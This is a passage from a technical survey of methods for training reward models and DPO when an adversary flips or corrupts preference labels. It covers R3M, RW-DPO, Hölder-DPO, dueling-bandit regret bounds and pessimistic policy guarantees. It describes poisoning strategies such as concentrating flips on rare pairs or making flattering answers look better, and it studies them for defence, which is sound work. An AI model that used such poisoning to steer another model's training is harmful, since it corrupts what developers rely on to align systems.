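ℓ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

over the reward model and all the shifts. The second term is an ℓ1 penalty, which charges for a shift in proportion to its size and so leaves many shifts at exactly zero. For a fixed reward model, the best shift is

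δ = max(ln((1 − λ)/λ) − m, 0).

Training alternates between applying this formula and taking an ordinary gradient step on the reward model, so the extra computation is negligible. With λ = 0.3, the formula raises any margin below 0.85 to 0.85, so it shifts a label at m = −1 by 1.85 and leaves a label at m = 2 unchanged.

Substituting the best shift back into the loss gives a loss in which each label pushes its margin up with the usual force, 1/(1 + e^m), capped at λ. With λ = 0.3, a wrong label at m = −5 pushes with a force of 0.3 instead of 0.99, and it keeps some influence on the reward model however negative its margin gets.

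The resulting loss is convex, so a linear reward model can't get stuck in a poor local minimum as it can with trimming. But the global minimum may also be poor: in the example with factual errors, R3M gives a negative weight for every λ, because the 20 large differences still outweigh the 80 small ones. The loss also falls toward zero as the margin grows, so Long and Servedio's result about random flips applies to it.

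Bukharin and colleagues proved an error bound for a finite table of prompts and responses with bounded rewards and shifts. If the table has k entries and s of the n labels have non-zero true shifts, the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most a constant times (s + k)/n. As the dataset grows, this bound goes to zero if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than n, for example as √n, but not if the corrupted share stays fixed.

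The constant is also large. It grows exponentially with the allowed size of the rewards and shifts, and when these add up to 3 in the theorem's measure, the bound is at least 7,800 times the corrupted share. A bigger problem is that the theorem sets the penalty so high that every estimated shift is zero. It sets λ = 1 in the notation above, and no shift can improve the fit to a label enough to offset that penalty. The method is then ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards, so the theorem provides no evidence that the shifts help or that they identify incorrect labels.

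The experiments are better evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots using preferences computed from the true reward, with three kinds of error added, and R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 conditions. The most adversarial kind flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward gaps in each batch. Both methods mostly failed when 25% of labels were flipped this way. R3M reached 21%, 26% and 16% of the performance possible with the true reward on the three robots, compared with 9%, 21% and 8% for the ordinary loss.

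They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human preferences without flipping any labels. The DPO version of R3M beat the starting model on 64.1% of dialogue prompts and 62.1% of summarization prompts, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. With 800 test prompts per task, these leads are less than two standard errors. A third method trained DPO, dropped the comparisons with small or negative margins and trained again. It scored slightly higher than R3M on summarization, at 62.6%, but lower than both R3M and ordinary DPO on dialogue, at 55.1%.

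### Reversing a label

If a label is wrong, the opposite label is right, so dropping it wastes information. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

This is the formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate 1 − w for each label. At w = 1 the label counts as correct, at w = 1/2 it has no influence, and at w = 0 it counts as reversed. The method, RW-DPO, minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities plus a penalty on each weight below 1.

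Without the penalty, the learner would reverse every label that contradicts its prediction. The penalty rises as w falls, but it stops rising at a chosen "saturation weight", so the penalty for full reversal is finite. With one of the settings that Luo and colleagues recommend, it is 1.03. By the identity behind the hedged loss, reversing a label with a negative margin m lowers its loss by |m|, so under this setting full reversal can reduce the total loss, including the penalty, only if |m| exceeds 1.03.

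The algorithm works as follows:

1. It fits ordinary DPO with every weight at 1.
2. It divides each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all the margins, which gives a standardized margin z.
3. It keeps w = 1 if z is above −c, where c is a chosen cut. Otherwise it sets w = v(1 + t)/(2t(1 + v)), where t = tanh(|z|/2) and v starts at e^c − 1.
4. It fits DPO again with the new weights and returns to the second step. As a label's weight falls, so does its v, which reaches zero at the saturation weight. The next update then sets w to 0.

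With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, a label that stays at z = −3 gets successive weights of 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24 and 0. Labels with z between −1.87 and −1 settle at a weight above zero. With a saturation weight of 0.005, reversal is impossible at this cut and no weight falls below 0.61. Even a weight of 0.61 reduces the force with which a label pushes its margin up at m = −3 to 0.02, compared with 0.95 in ordinary DPO.

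### What one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on finding flipped labels that applies to every method. Suppose someone knows the true rewards, and a label is equally likely to be honest or flipped. The best test calls the label flipped if it favours the response with the lower reward. This is wrong whenever the honest labeller happened to prefer that response, so the test's error rate is

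1/(1 + e^|m|),

where m is the margin under the true rewards. The rate is 27% at |m| = 1 and 5% at |m| = 3.

Flips are usually less common than that, which makes it harder to justify treating a label as flipped. If only 10% of labels are flipped at random, a label that contradicts the true reward is more likely to be flipped than honest only when the reward gap exceeds ln 9, or about 2.20.

| True reward gap | Error of the best test, even odds of a flip | Chance that a contradicting label is flipped, ε = 0.1 |
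|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |

Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. If all n comparisons have a gap of |m|, the expected number of mistakes is about n · e^(−|m|), which falls below one only when |m| exceeds ln n. That threshold is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 for a million. At a gap of 9.2, honest labellers would choose the worse response once in 10,000 comparisons. If a fixed share of the comparisons have gaps below some constant, the chance of identifying all the flips goes to zero as the dataset grows.

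A developer therefore can't clean close comparisons using only one label per pair, however good the reward model is, and would need more information, such as repeated labels on the same pair. Removing the suspicious labels anyway makes close preferences look stronger than they are, as when trimming turned 70 against 30 into 70 against 20. A corrected loss avoids this problem when flips are random and occur at a known rate.

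Undetected flips on close comparisons also make all the rewards look smaller. Luo and colleagues point out that clear comparisons determine which responses rank higher, but the size of the gaps can only be estimated from how often honest labellers disagree on close comparisons. Undetected flips are counted as honest disagreement, which raises that rate.

### How well reversal works

The main theorem for RW-DPO allows a fixed share of labels to be flipped, which R3M's bound doesn't handle. It assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed number of features, that the true reward gaps grow faster than ln n, and that the cut c shrinks to zero. The adversary may see the responses, but not the labels, before choosing which labels to flip. The first DPO fit must also approach the right direction, meaning the right relative sizes of the weights. Under these conditions, the estimated direction stays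 accurate, and the shares of flips missed and of honest labels wrongly flagged both go to zero.

The condition on the first fit excludes much of what an adversary could do. If a false reward disagrees with the true one on 20% of comparisons, an adversary can flip exactly those labels and make the dataset look as though it came from the false reward. Luo and colleagues note that DPO would then move toward the false reward and RW-DPO would stay there. The theorem also does not show that repeating the procedure improves the direction, because its error bound at least triples with each pass.

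The simulations of the method used 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and 10 or 50 features. All the methods were tuned using clean labels for a fifth of the comparisons, and a developer under attack might not have such labels. The table gives the error in the estimated weights, as a fraction of their true size, when the flips were random. "Shifts" is a logistic regression with the same kind of penalty as R3M, and "one flip rate" gives every label the same w.

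| Method | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| Trimming | 0.722 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.412 | 0.620 |
| Shifts | 0.466 | 0.252 | 0.302 | 0.406 | 0.611 |
| One flip rate | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 |

RW-DPO's advantage is clearest on clean labels, where trimming has more than four times the error of DPO. When some labels are flipped, RW-DPO does little better than assuming a single flip rate for all labels. Almost all of its gain over DPO comes from better estimates of the size of the weights, because random flips in this design don't bias their direction.

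When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature and did bias the direction, RW-DPO helped only a little. With 10% of labels flipped, its direction was off by 14 degrees and DPO's by 16. With 40% flipped, both were off by more than 58 degrees.

Detection worked well when the only labels flipped were for clear preferences, those with a true gap of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the honest labels. Trimming did about as well, at 94% and 0.4%. The shifts flagged 99% of the flips but also 35% of the honest labels, so four in five of their flags were wrong.

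Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback after randomly flipping some of the labels. A separate reward model compared the Qwen model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO, a rival method, uses a fixed formula to mix each label with its opposite.

| | No flips | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
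|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO win rate | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO win rate, given the true ε | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO win rate | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO win rate | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Share of flips that RW-DPO flagged | – | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| Share of RW-DPO's flags that were flips | – | 24% | 40% | 50% |

RW-DPO maintained its win rate even though it missed about 70% of the flipped labels and at least half of the labels it flagged were honest. PLC-DPO did equally well while spreading its corrections evenly over flipped and honest labels. Finding the wrong labels therefore can't be the main reason for these results. Both methods reduce the influence of labels that the model contradicts, which may be enough to explain the results.

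The win rate may also be a poor measure of what the model learned about the preferences. As the flip rate rose from zero to 0.3, RW-DPO's accuracy on clean held-out comparisons fell from 65.1% to 61.2%, while its win rate went up. DPO's accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 65.3%, while its win rate collapsed. The theorems don't cover this experiment's settings, which reduced the weights of suspect labels but never reversed them.

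### Losses that leave suspect labels out

A loss can also discount suspect labels without giving each one a weight or a shift. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, designed Hölder-DPO so that a label's influence fades to nothing as the model contradicts it more strongly. Statisticians call such a loss "redescending". With p = σ(m), the loss on each comparison is

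−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ),

where γ is usually 2. The next table shows how strongly a label pushes its own margin up under each approach. For trimming, it assumes that the algorithm drops labels at −3 and below. For RW-DPO, it uses a cut of 1, a saturation weight of 0.3 and a spread of 1.

| Rule | m = 2 | m = 0 | m = −1 | m = −3 | m = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
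| Trimming | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| R3M, λ = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RW-DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

At γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss is symmetric, because its values at m and −m always add up to −1. It therefore withstands random flips, as the sigmoid loss does, but it also discards the size of the preference. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the true model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero, which excludes close comparisons.

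Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flag that many comparisons, choosing those with the lowest likelihood. On film reviews with clear differences in sentiment, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20%. At a flip rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2 and 44% with γ = 8, so the estimate depends heavily on γ, which the developer has to choose.

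Estimates for real data vary even more. On HH-RLHF, R3M gave 1.2% of comparisons a positive shift and Hölder-DPO estimated that 25% of labels were wrong, while the figure given earlier from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* was 39%. These estimates depend on the model and threshold, which is another reason not to use them as a limit on the adversary. Removing flagged comparisons can still help. When Fujisawa and colleagues removed the comparisons Hölder-DPO flagged, every training method they tried improved, and ordinary DPO trained on the remaining data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset.

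The optimal-transport paper's own method, SelectiveRM, works on scores for single responses instead of comparisons. It matches recorded scores with the reward model's predictions, and a match is better if the scores agree and the responses have similar meanings. The method keeps only the best matches, covering a share κ of the data, and leaves the rest out of training. The best κ was about 1 minus the flip rate. On the HelpSteer dataset with flipped labels, SelectiveRM reduced the squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. Most of this reduction came from leaving data out, since a version that ignored meaning reached 0.065.

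SelectiveRM's theorem bounds the error only on the data it keeps, so it gives no protection if the method throws away correct labels. The paper concedes that an adversary could defeat it with errors that imitate the patterns of clean data. For example, if someone reverses most of the labels on one topic, the wrong labels agree with their neighbours, and the method would discard the correct ones.

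## Learning online while some labels are flipped

The methods described so far start from a finished dataset. A developer can also collect labels during training, which lets the learner choose what to compare next and return to questions it is unsure about. But an adversary who flips a few early labels can make the learner stop trying a good response, and the learner then never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) notes that when the feedback is a numerical reward, an attacker can make an undefended learner take almost any chosen action in nearly every round, using total corruption that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

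### Regret and the flip budget

The standard model for comparisons is the contextual dueling bandit. In each of T rounds a prompt arrives, the learner picks two responses, and a labeller compares them. The adversary may flip the label before the learner sees it. The learner's score is its regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best response both times:

regret = sum over rounds of [2r(best) − r(first) − r(second)].

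If the best response has a reward of 1 and the learner compares responses worth 0.9 and 0.7, it loses 0.4 in that round. The average loss per round shrinks toward zero if regret over T rounds grows like √T, but stays constant if regret is proportional to T.

The adversary may flip at most C of the T labels. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lets it decide whether to flip each label after seeing the chosen pair and the honest label. Researchers call this a strong adversary, but unlike an adversary under strong contamination, it can't see future labels. A weak adversary must decide before the learner chooses the pair.

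Acting second is useful because a strong adversary can do nothing in most rounds and save its budget for choices that the learner rarely makes, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) explains. Suppose a learner chooses at random and compares a certain pair in 1% of rounds. A strong adversary with ten flips can reverse the first ten labels on that pair. A weak adversary uses up a flip on each attempt, whether or not the pair comes up, so its ten attempts would reverse 0.1 labels on average.

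*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) showed that when numerical rewards depend linearly on d features, corruption adds regret of order dC against a strong adversary and √d · C against a weak one. With 100 features, that is a tenfold difference. The paper also proved that if the learner doesn't randomize, corruption adds regret of order dC against either adversary, because the adversary can predict the learner's choices.

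### Weighting each comparison by its uncertainty

Di and colleagues assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their learner is therefore a form of logistic regression and not a language model. Write x for the difference between the two responses' features. The learner's uncertainty about a comparison is

u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

where the matrix Σ records which features earlier comparisons covered. It starts as a constant λ times the identity matrix, and each comparison adds s · w · xxᵀ to it. Here w is the comparison's weight, and s is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps that can occur. The uncertainty is large when few earlier comparisons involved the same features.

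A flip does most harm where the uncertainty is large, since few other labels are there to contradict it. The learner therefore gives each comparison the weight

w = min(1, h/u),

where h is a cap on the influence of any one label. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner fits a weighted logistic regression to the labels collected so far, with a penalty on large parameters.
2. It picks the pair with the highest score, which is the sum of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus of R · u for uncertainty.
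3. It computes the weight w for that pair.
4. It receives the label, which the adversary may have flipped, and adds it to the data with weight w.

A label's weight depends only on the pair and on earlier rounds, so the adversary can't change it by flipping the current label. An honest but surprising label counts as much as an expected one, whereas trimming and similar methods would discount it for contradicting the model.

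The table shows how the cap works when every comparison has the same single feature difference of 1, with λ = 1, s = 0.2 and h = 0.1.

| Total weight of earlier comparisons | Uncertainty u | Weight w | Influence of a flip, w · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 120 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 495 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,995 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Without weights, a flip's influence would equal the uncertainty, so flipping the first label would have ten times the influence the cap allows.

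The number R in the second step is the confidence radius. The learner sets it so that, with high probability, every estimated reward gap is within R · u of the true gap. Each flip can add at most h to the radius this requires, so C flips add at most hC. Leaving out constants and logarithms, as in the rest of this section's formulas,

R = √(d/s) + hC.

The first term covers the honest labellers' randomness and the second covers the adversary.

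### Balancing the cap

The regret in any round is at most 2Ru. This follows from the way the learner picks pairs: it could have paired the best response with either of the two it chose, and neither of those pairs had a higher score. Total regret therefore depends on how fast the uncertainties shrink. Over the rounds with full weight, they add up to at most √(dT/s). Over the rounds with reduced weight, they add up to at most d/(hs). This gives

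regret ≤ R · [√(dT/s) + d/(hs)].

A high cap lets flips move the estimate, while a low cap throws away so much of each label that the learner has to explore for longer. Di and colleagues set h = √(d/s)/C. The adversary's part of the radius, hC, then equals the honest part, and the regret is of order

d√T/s + dC/s.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced the weights for numerical rewards. In earlier analyses, each unit of corruption widened the radius by a constant, which led to a corruption term of dC√T. With ten features (d), 1,000 flips (C) and a million rounds (T), that term is ten million, or ten per round, which is useless as a guarantee. The weights reduce it to dC, or 10,000, which equals the d√T regret from learning without corruption.

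The factor 1/s is about 5 if reward gaps never exceed 1, but 405 if they can reach 6, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at a gap of 6 and labels carry little information about the gap's size. Di and colleagues' second algorithm, for the Bradley–Terry model, uses the slope near each comparison instead of the smallest slope. This removes 1/s from the √T term but leaves it in the corruption term, since the adversary can concentrate its flips on very unequal pairs. The new bound also has a term that grows with 1/s² but not with T. With ten features and gaps of up to 6, the second bound is smaller than the first only after more than a billion rounds, if the formulas are taken literally.

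In simulations with five features, 32 possible responses and 2,000 rounds, Di and colleagues allowed 45 flips. They tried four attacks: flipping the first 45 labels, flipping at random, flipping only labels that agreed with the true preference, and making one inferior response win all its comparisons. The third attack led to much higher regret because it left the labels that were already wrong in place. The weighted learner performed well under all four attacks with the same settings, whereas Di and colleagues had to retune the three unweighted rivals for each attack. When they varied the number of flips from 20 to 200, regret grew roughly linearly, as the theorem predicts.

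### Why no learner can do much better

Di and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same order, (d√T + dC)/s, so their first algorithm is minimax-optimal up to logarithmic factors. The d√T term holds even with honest labels, because the true parameters can be so close to zero that T comparisons don't reveal their signs.

The dC term comes from a simple attack. Suppose there are d responses, each with its own feature. One has value 1/4 and the rest have value 0. The adversary knows which one is best and replaces the label with a coin toss in the first C comparisons that involve it. Comparisons between two zero-value responses are coin tosses already, so the labels don't help the learner find the best response until the adversary has used up its budget.

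With 100 responses and a budget of 50, the learner fills 2,500 places in 1,250 rounds, so at most 50 responses can have appeared 50 times or more. If the best response is one of the others, the learner has seen only coin tosses and has lost 1/2 in each of at least 1,200 rounds, for a regret of at least 600. Doubling either the number of responses or the budget roughly doubles this regret.

The proof of the lower bound uses a link function with a constant slope instead of the logistic curve, so the second algorithm can improve on the √T term for the Bradley–Terry model without contradicting the bound.

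Late labels also add regret. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends the weighting to labels that arrive after an unknown delay. If an adversary controls the delays and they add up to Λ rounds, the extra regret is of order d√Λ. A total delay of 10,000 rounds therefore adds about as much regret as 100 flips.

### When the budget is unknown or keeps growing

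The cap h depends on C, which a developer rarely knows, so Di and colleagues guess a budget for the number of flips. The regret bound holds with the guess in place of C if the true number of flips is no higher than the guess, but otherwise there is no useful guarantee. A guess of √T is a natural choice because it keeps the regret at order d√T, the same as for clean labels. For a million rounds, this covers 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels.

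A learner that withstands more flips must accept more regret when no labels are flipped. He et al. proved, for numerical rewards, that if a learner's regret on clean data is at most G, a strong adversary can force regret proportional to T with a budget of order G/d. A learner with low regret rarely tries options that look inferior. If there are d such options, it tries at least one of them no more than about G/d times, and the adversary can fake the results of those trials. With ten features and a million rounds, withstanding 10,000 flips means accepting a regret of about 100,000 on clean labels instead of 10,000.

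This tradeoff is specific to strong adversaries. Learners with numerical rewards can adapt to an unknown budget if the adversary commits before the learner chooses. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound of d√T + d^1.5 · C for this case when each round's options are drawn independently, and extends it to options that depend on the previous round's.

If the adversary can flip a fixed fraction α of all labels, then C = αT and the corruption term is dαT, so the learner may lose an amount of order dα per round however long it trains. In the example with d responses, an adversary can hide the best response for the whole run by corrupting at most a fraction 4/d of the labels, which is 0.4% when there are 1,000 responses.

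That example is extreme because feedback on one response gives the learner no information about any other. Still, the dependence on d makes the bounds hard to apply to language models, which have billions of parameters and no fixed list of features. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weights to nonlinear reward functions. Its algorithm's regret is of order √T + C, apart from factors that depend on the function class, but the feedback is numerical. Di and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

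### Protecting the worst outcomes

A policy with a high average reward can still do very badly in rare cases. A policy that earns 10 in 95% of cases and −50 in the other 5% averages 7, more than a policy that always earns 6. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. When q, the share of outcomes counted, is 5%, the first policy scores −50 and the second scores 6.

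In each of T episodes, their learner carries out a sequence of actions, and a labeller compares the result with a fixed reference sequence. The adversary sees the honest label and may flip up to C labels in total. The learner gets one label per episode, so it can't defend itself by asking the same question repeatedly. Rewards are again linear in d known features, and the learner uses the same weights as before. When it knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret is of order

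(d/s) · √(T/q) + dC/(sq).

At q = 1, this is Di and colleagues' bound. Going from the average of all outcomes to the worst 1% multiplies the statistical term by 10 and the corruption term by 100. Over a million episodes, the corruption term therefore becomes the larger of the two at 100 flips instead of 1,000.

The two terms grow at different rates. An outcome in the worst share counts 1/q times as much as it does in the ordinary average, but only a share q of outcomes fall there, so the weights over all episodes still add up to about T. This fixed total limits the increase in the statistical term to 1/√q. The corruption term comes from the episodes whose labels the learner has down-weighted. There may be few of these, but all of them could fall among the worst outcomes, so the proof has to allow the full factor of 1/q for each. Ni and Lai don't prove a matching lower bound, so a better method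 might avoid some of this increase.

If the learner must also learn how its actions affect the environment, the regret has another term that grows with 1/q. For example, suppose an outcome is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, where p is below q. The average over the worst fraction q of outcomes is then 1 − p/q. With q = 5%, misjudging p by one percentage point changes this average by 0.2.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem with two reward features, nine possible strategies and four final outcomes. They set q = 20% and allowed 20 flips in 6,000 episodes. The four attacks were similar to those of Di and colleagues: flipping early labels, flipping at random, flipping labels that agreed with the true preference, and promoting a chosen wrong target. The rival method gave every label full weight and used a wider confidence radius to allow for the flips. The table shows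 the range of average regret across the four attacks, with ten trials of each.

| | Weighted | Equal weights, wider radius |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of actions known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Effects of actions learned | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

The weighted method's regret varied by less than 4% between attacks. This suggests that most of the regret came from the extra exploration that the assumed budget requires, and little from the flips.

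The weights are clearly a better defence than a wider radius alone, but at these budgets a third method, which assumed that all labels were honest, sometimes had lower regret than either defended method. Its confidence sets were unreliable, however. When the effects of actions were known and the attack flipped labels that agreed with the true preference, its sets contained the true reward from start to finish in only 80% of trials with 60 flips, and in no trials with 80 flips. Both defended methods kept the true reward inside their sets in every trial.

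## From a corrupted dataset to a policy guarantee

An online learner can ask for more labels where it is unsure, but a developer with a finished dataset has to choose a policy using only the comparisons already in it. A reward estimate that is accurate on average over those comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose flattering answers appear in 1% of the comparisons, always against plain answers, and their true reward is 2 lower. An adversary who controls 1% of the labels can make the flattering answers' reward look 2 higher. The error in the reward gap is 4 on those comparisons but only 0.04 averaged over the dataset. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward will still give a flattering answer to every prompt, and its true reward will be 2 lower than if it gave plain answers.

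The dataset in this example has poor coverage, meaning the compared responses don't represent those the policy produces. A useful guarantee has to bound the suboptimality gap, which is the true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of a comparison policy, such as the best one.

### From labels to reward weights

Zhou and colleagues derive such guarantees by reducing the problem to logistic regression. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a labeller prefers the first response is σ(θ · x), where θ holds the true weights and x is the first response's features minus the second's. The learner estimates θ from the corrupted labels, and a bound on the error in that estimate gives a bound on how much reward the policy can lose.

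Their estimator minimizes the same corrected loss as rDPO, or the ordinary logistic loss if there are no random flips. It doesn't drop or reweight any labels, but it can still limit the damage because flipping a label changes that label's loss by exactly its margin, which is linear in the weights. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient of the average loss by x/n, whatever the weights are. If x has length at most 1, an adversary who flips αn labels shifts the gradient by at most α.

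How far this moves the estimate depends on how sharply the loss curves. Let B be the largest reward gap that the theory allows between two responses. The curvature is at least the variation of the features in the data times

γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

which is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of B. Under uniform coverage, the features vary by at least ξ in every direction. (Formally, ξ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ.) The error in the weights is then of order

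α/(γξ) + 1/(γξ√n).

The second term vanishes as the dataset grows, but the first does not. If a policy maximizes the estimated reward, its true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the error in the weights, because the estimate may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

Without uniform coverage, some weights may be almost unknown, like the one for flattery. Zhou and colleagues then measure the error differently, counting each direction in proportion to its variation in the data. This error is of order

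Γ = √α/γ + √(d/n)/γ.

The corruption term is now √α because the adversary can concentrate its corruption on a direction that only a fraction α of the comparisons cover. The data vary little in that direction, so the same amount of corruption does more damage.

### Choosing a policy pessimistically

To turn Γ into a guarantee, the developer uses pessimism. This means collecting all the weights that the corrupted data leave plausible, which form a region of radius Γ around the estimate, and choosing the policy that does best in the worst of these cases:

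maximize over policies [ minimum over plausible weights of (policy's reward − reference policy's reward) ].

This is another minimax rule, in which the adversary picks the reward instead of the labels. If 1% of the labels may be false, reward weights that penalize flattery are still plausible, so the policy avoids flattery. The rule subtracts the reward of a fixed reference policy because labels reveal only differences between rewards.

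The reference policy scores zero under this rule, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the region contains the true weights, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy, however many labels the adversary controls. But with heavy corruption, the region may be so wide that the rule can't improve on the reference policy.

The loss against any other comparison policy is at most 2Γ · √(3dK). K, the relative condition number, is the ratio of how much the comparison policy's responses differ from the reference policy's to how much the responses in the dataset differ from each other, taken in the direction where this ratio is largest. If the two policies differ in flattery on every prompt, but only 1% of the comparisons in the dataset are between responses that differ in flattery, K is about 100. If neither policy flatters, a lack of flattering answers in the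 data doesn't affect K.

DPO has no such step. Zhou and colleagues analyse it for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. The labels again follow a logistic regression, whose weights are β times the difference between the best policy's weights and the starting model's. A bound on the error in estimating these weights limits how far the learned policy can be from the best one, and therefore how much reward is lost. But this limit depends on K_max, the largest K of any policy in the class. In the example, a policy that flatters half the time has a K of about 50, so the bound for DPO gets worse even if the best policy never flatters. Earlier work showed that standard DPO can't avoid this dependence.

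The bound for DPO still improves on earlier theory. Without uniform coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues had proved only that rDPO's loss shrinks as n^(−1/4) under random flips. Zhou and colleagues proved a rate of n^(−1/2) for the same method, so halving the sampling error takes four times as many labels instead of 16 times as many.

### What the bound is worth

The next table gives √α/γ, the corruption term without its constants and coverage factors. No policy can lose more than B, so a bound above B is useless.

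| Largest reward gap B | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 15 | 34 |

At α = 5%, every value is above B. With only ten features and K = 1, the coverage factor is about 11, which raises every entry in the table above B. The bound is then informative only when α is below about 0.03% for B = 1, or one label in 110,000 for B = 5. A gap of 5 means that labellers prefer the better response 99.3% of the time, which is not extreme.

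For DPO, the bound also grows with the size of the policy's weights. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 5 corresponds to a limit of 50 on the weights. With α = 5%, the corruption term is then about 2,000 before multiplying by the coverage factor.

Uniform coverage helps when α is small. With d features, ξ is at most 1/d, because the total variation is at most 1. For ten features and α = 0.1%, the largest possible ξ is 0.1, which makes α/(γξ) 0.05 for B = 1 and 1.5 for B = 5, before constants. If a developer trains a last layer on 4,096 fixed features, ten bad labels in a million bring α/(γξ) to 0.2, even with the best possible coverage and B = 1.

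The factor 1/γ reflects a real weakness of preference labels. At a reward gap of 5, honest labellers choose the worse response 0.7% of the time. An adversary who flips those few labels makes the fitted gap infinite unless the learner limits it, for example by B. When two responses are equally good, flipping 5% of the labels moves the fitted gap by only 0.2.

### Tampering after randomization

When labellers randomize their answers for privacy, tampering after the random flips weakens the guarantee more than tampering before them, because the learner's correction for the flips also magnifies any later tampering. The corruption term stays at √α/γ if the adversary acts before the flips, but becomes √α/(γ(1 − 2ε)) if the adversary acts afterwards.

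At a flip rate of 27%, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 2.16. Because the bound depends on the square root of α, tampering with 1% of the labels after randomization has the same effect on the bound as tampering with 4.7% before it. Under uniform coverage, where the bound is linear in α, the equivalent figure is 2.2%.

Zhou and colleagues compared tampering before and after label randomization by training GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic comparisons of cautious and risky financial choices. Llama 3 70B judged the trained model's answers against those of the starting model. When labellers randomly flipped 38% of their answers, rDPO won 65.8% of the time without tampering. Tampering with 10% of the labels reduced this to 64.4% if done before randomization and 58.6% if done afterwards. At a flip rate of 27%, the corresponding win rates were 69.6% and 65.4%, but that difference is smaller than the standard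 deviation between runs.

The researchers picked labels at random and made them wrong, so the tampering in this test wasn't adversarial. No later random flip could correct labels tampered with after randomization, so about 44% of the labels were wrong at the higher flip rate instead of 40%. The result shows that more wrong labels do more harm, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't test its worst case.

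### When the adversary can change the responses

Mandal and colleagues proved bounds for trimmed likelihood under three kinds of coverage, with an adversary who can alter responses as well as labels. Their theory applies to sequences of actions, but the formulas below are for a single response to each prompt.

Under uniform coverage, they describe the loss as growing like α^(1−o(1)), or almost linearly when α is very small. The full expression is α · e^√(ln(1/(2δα))), where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With α and δ both at 5%, the exponential is about 10, so the term is about 0.5 instead of the 0.05 that α alone would give.

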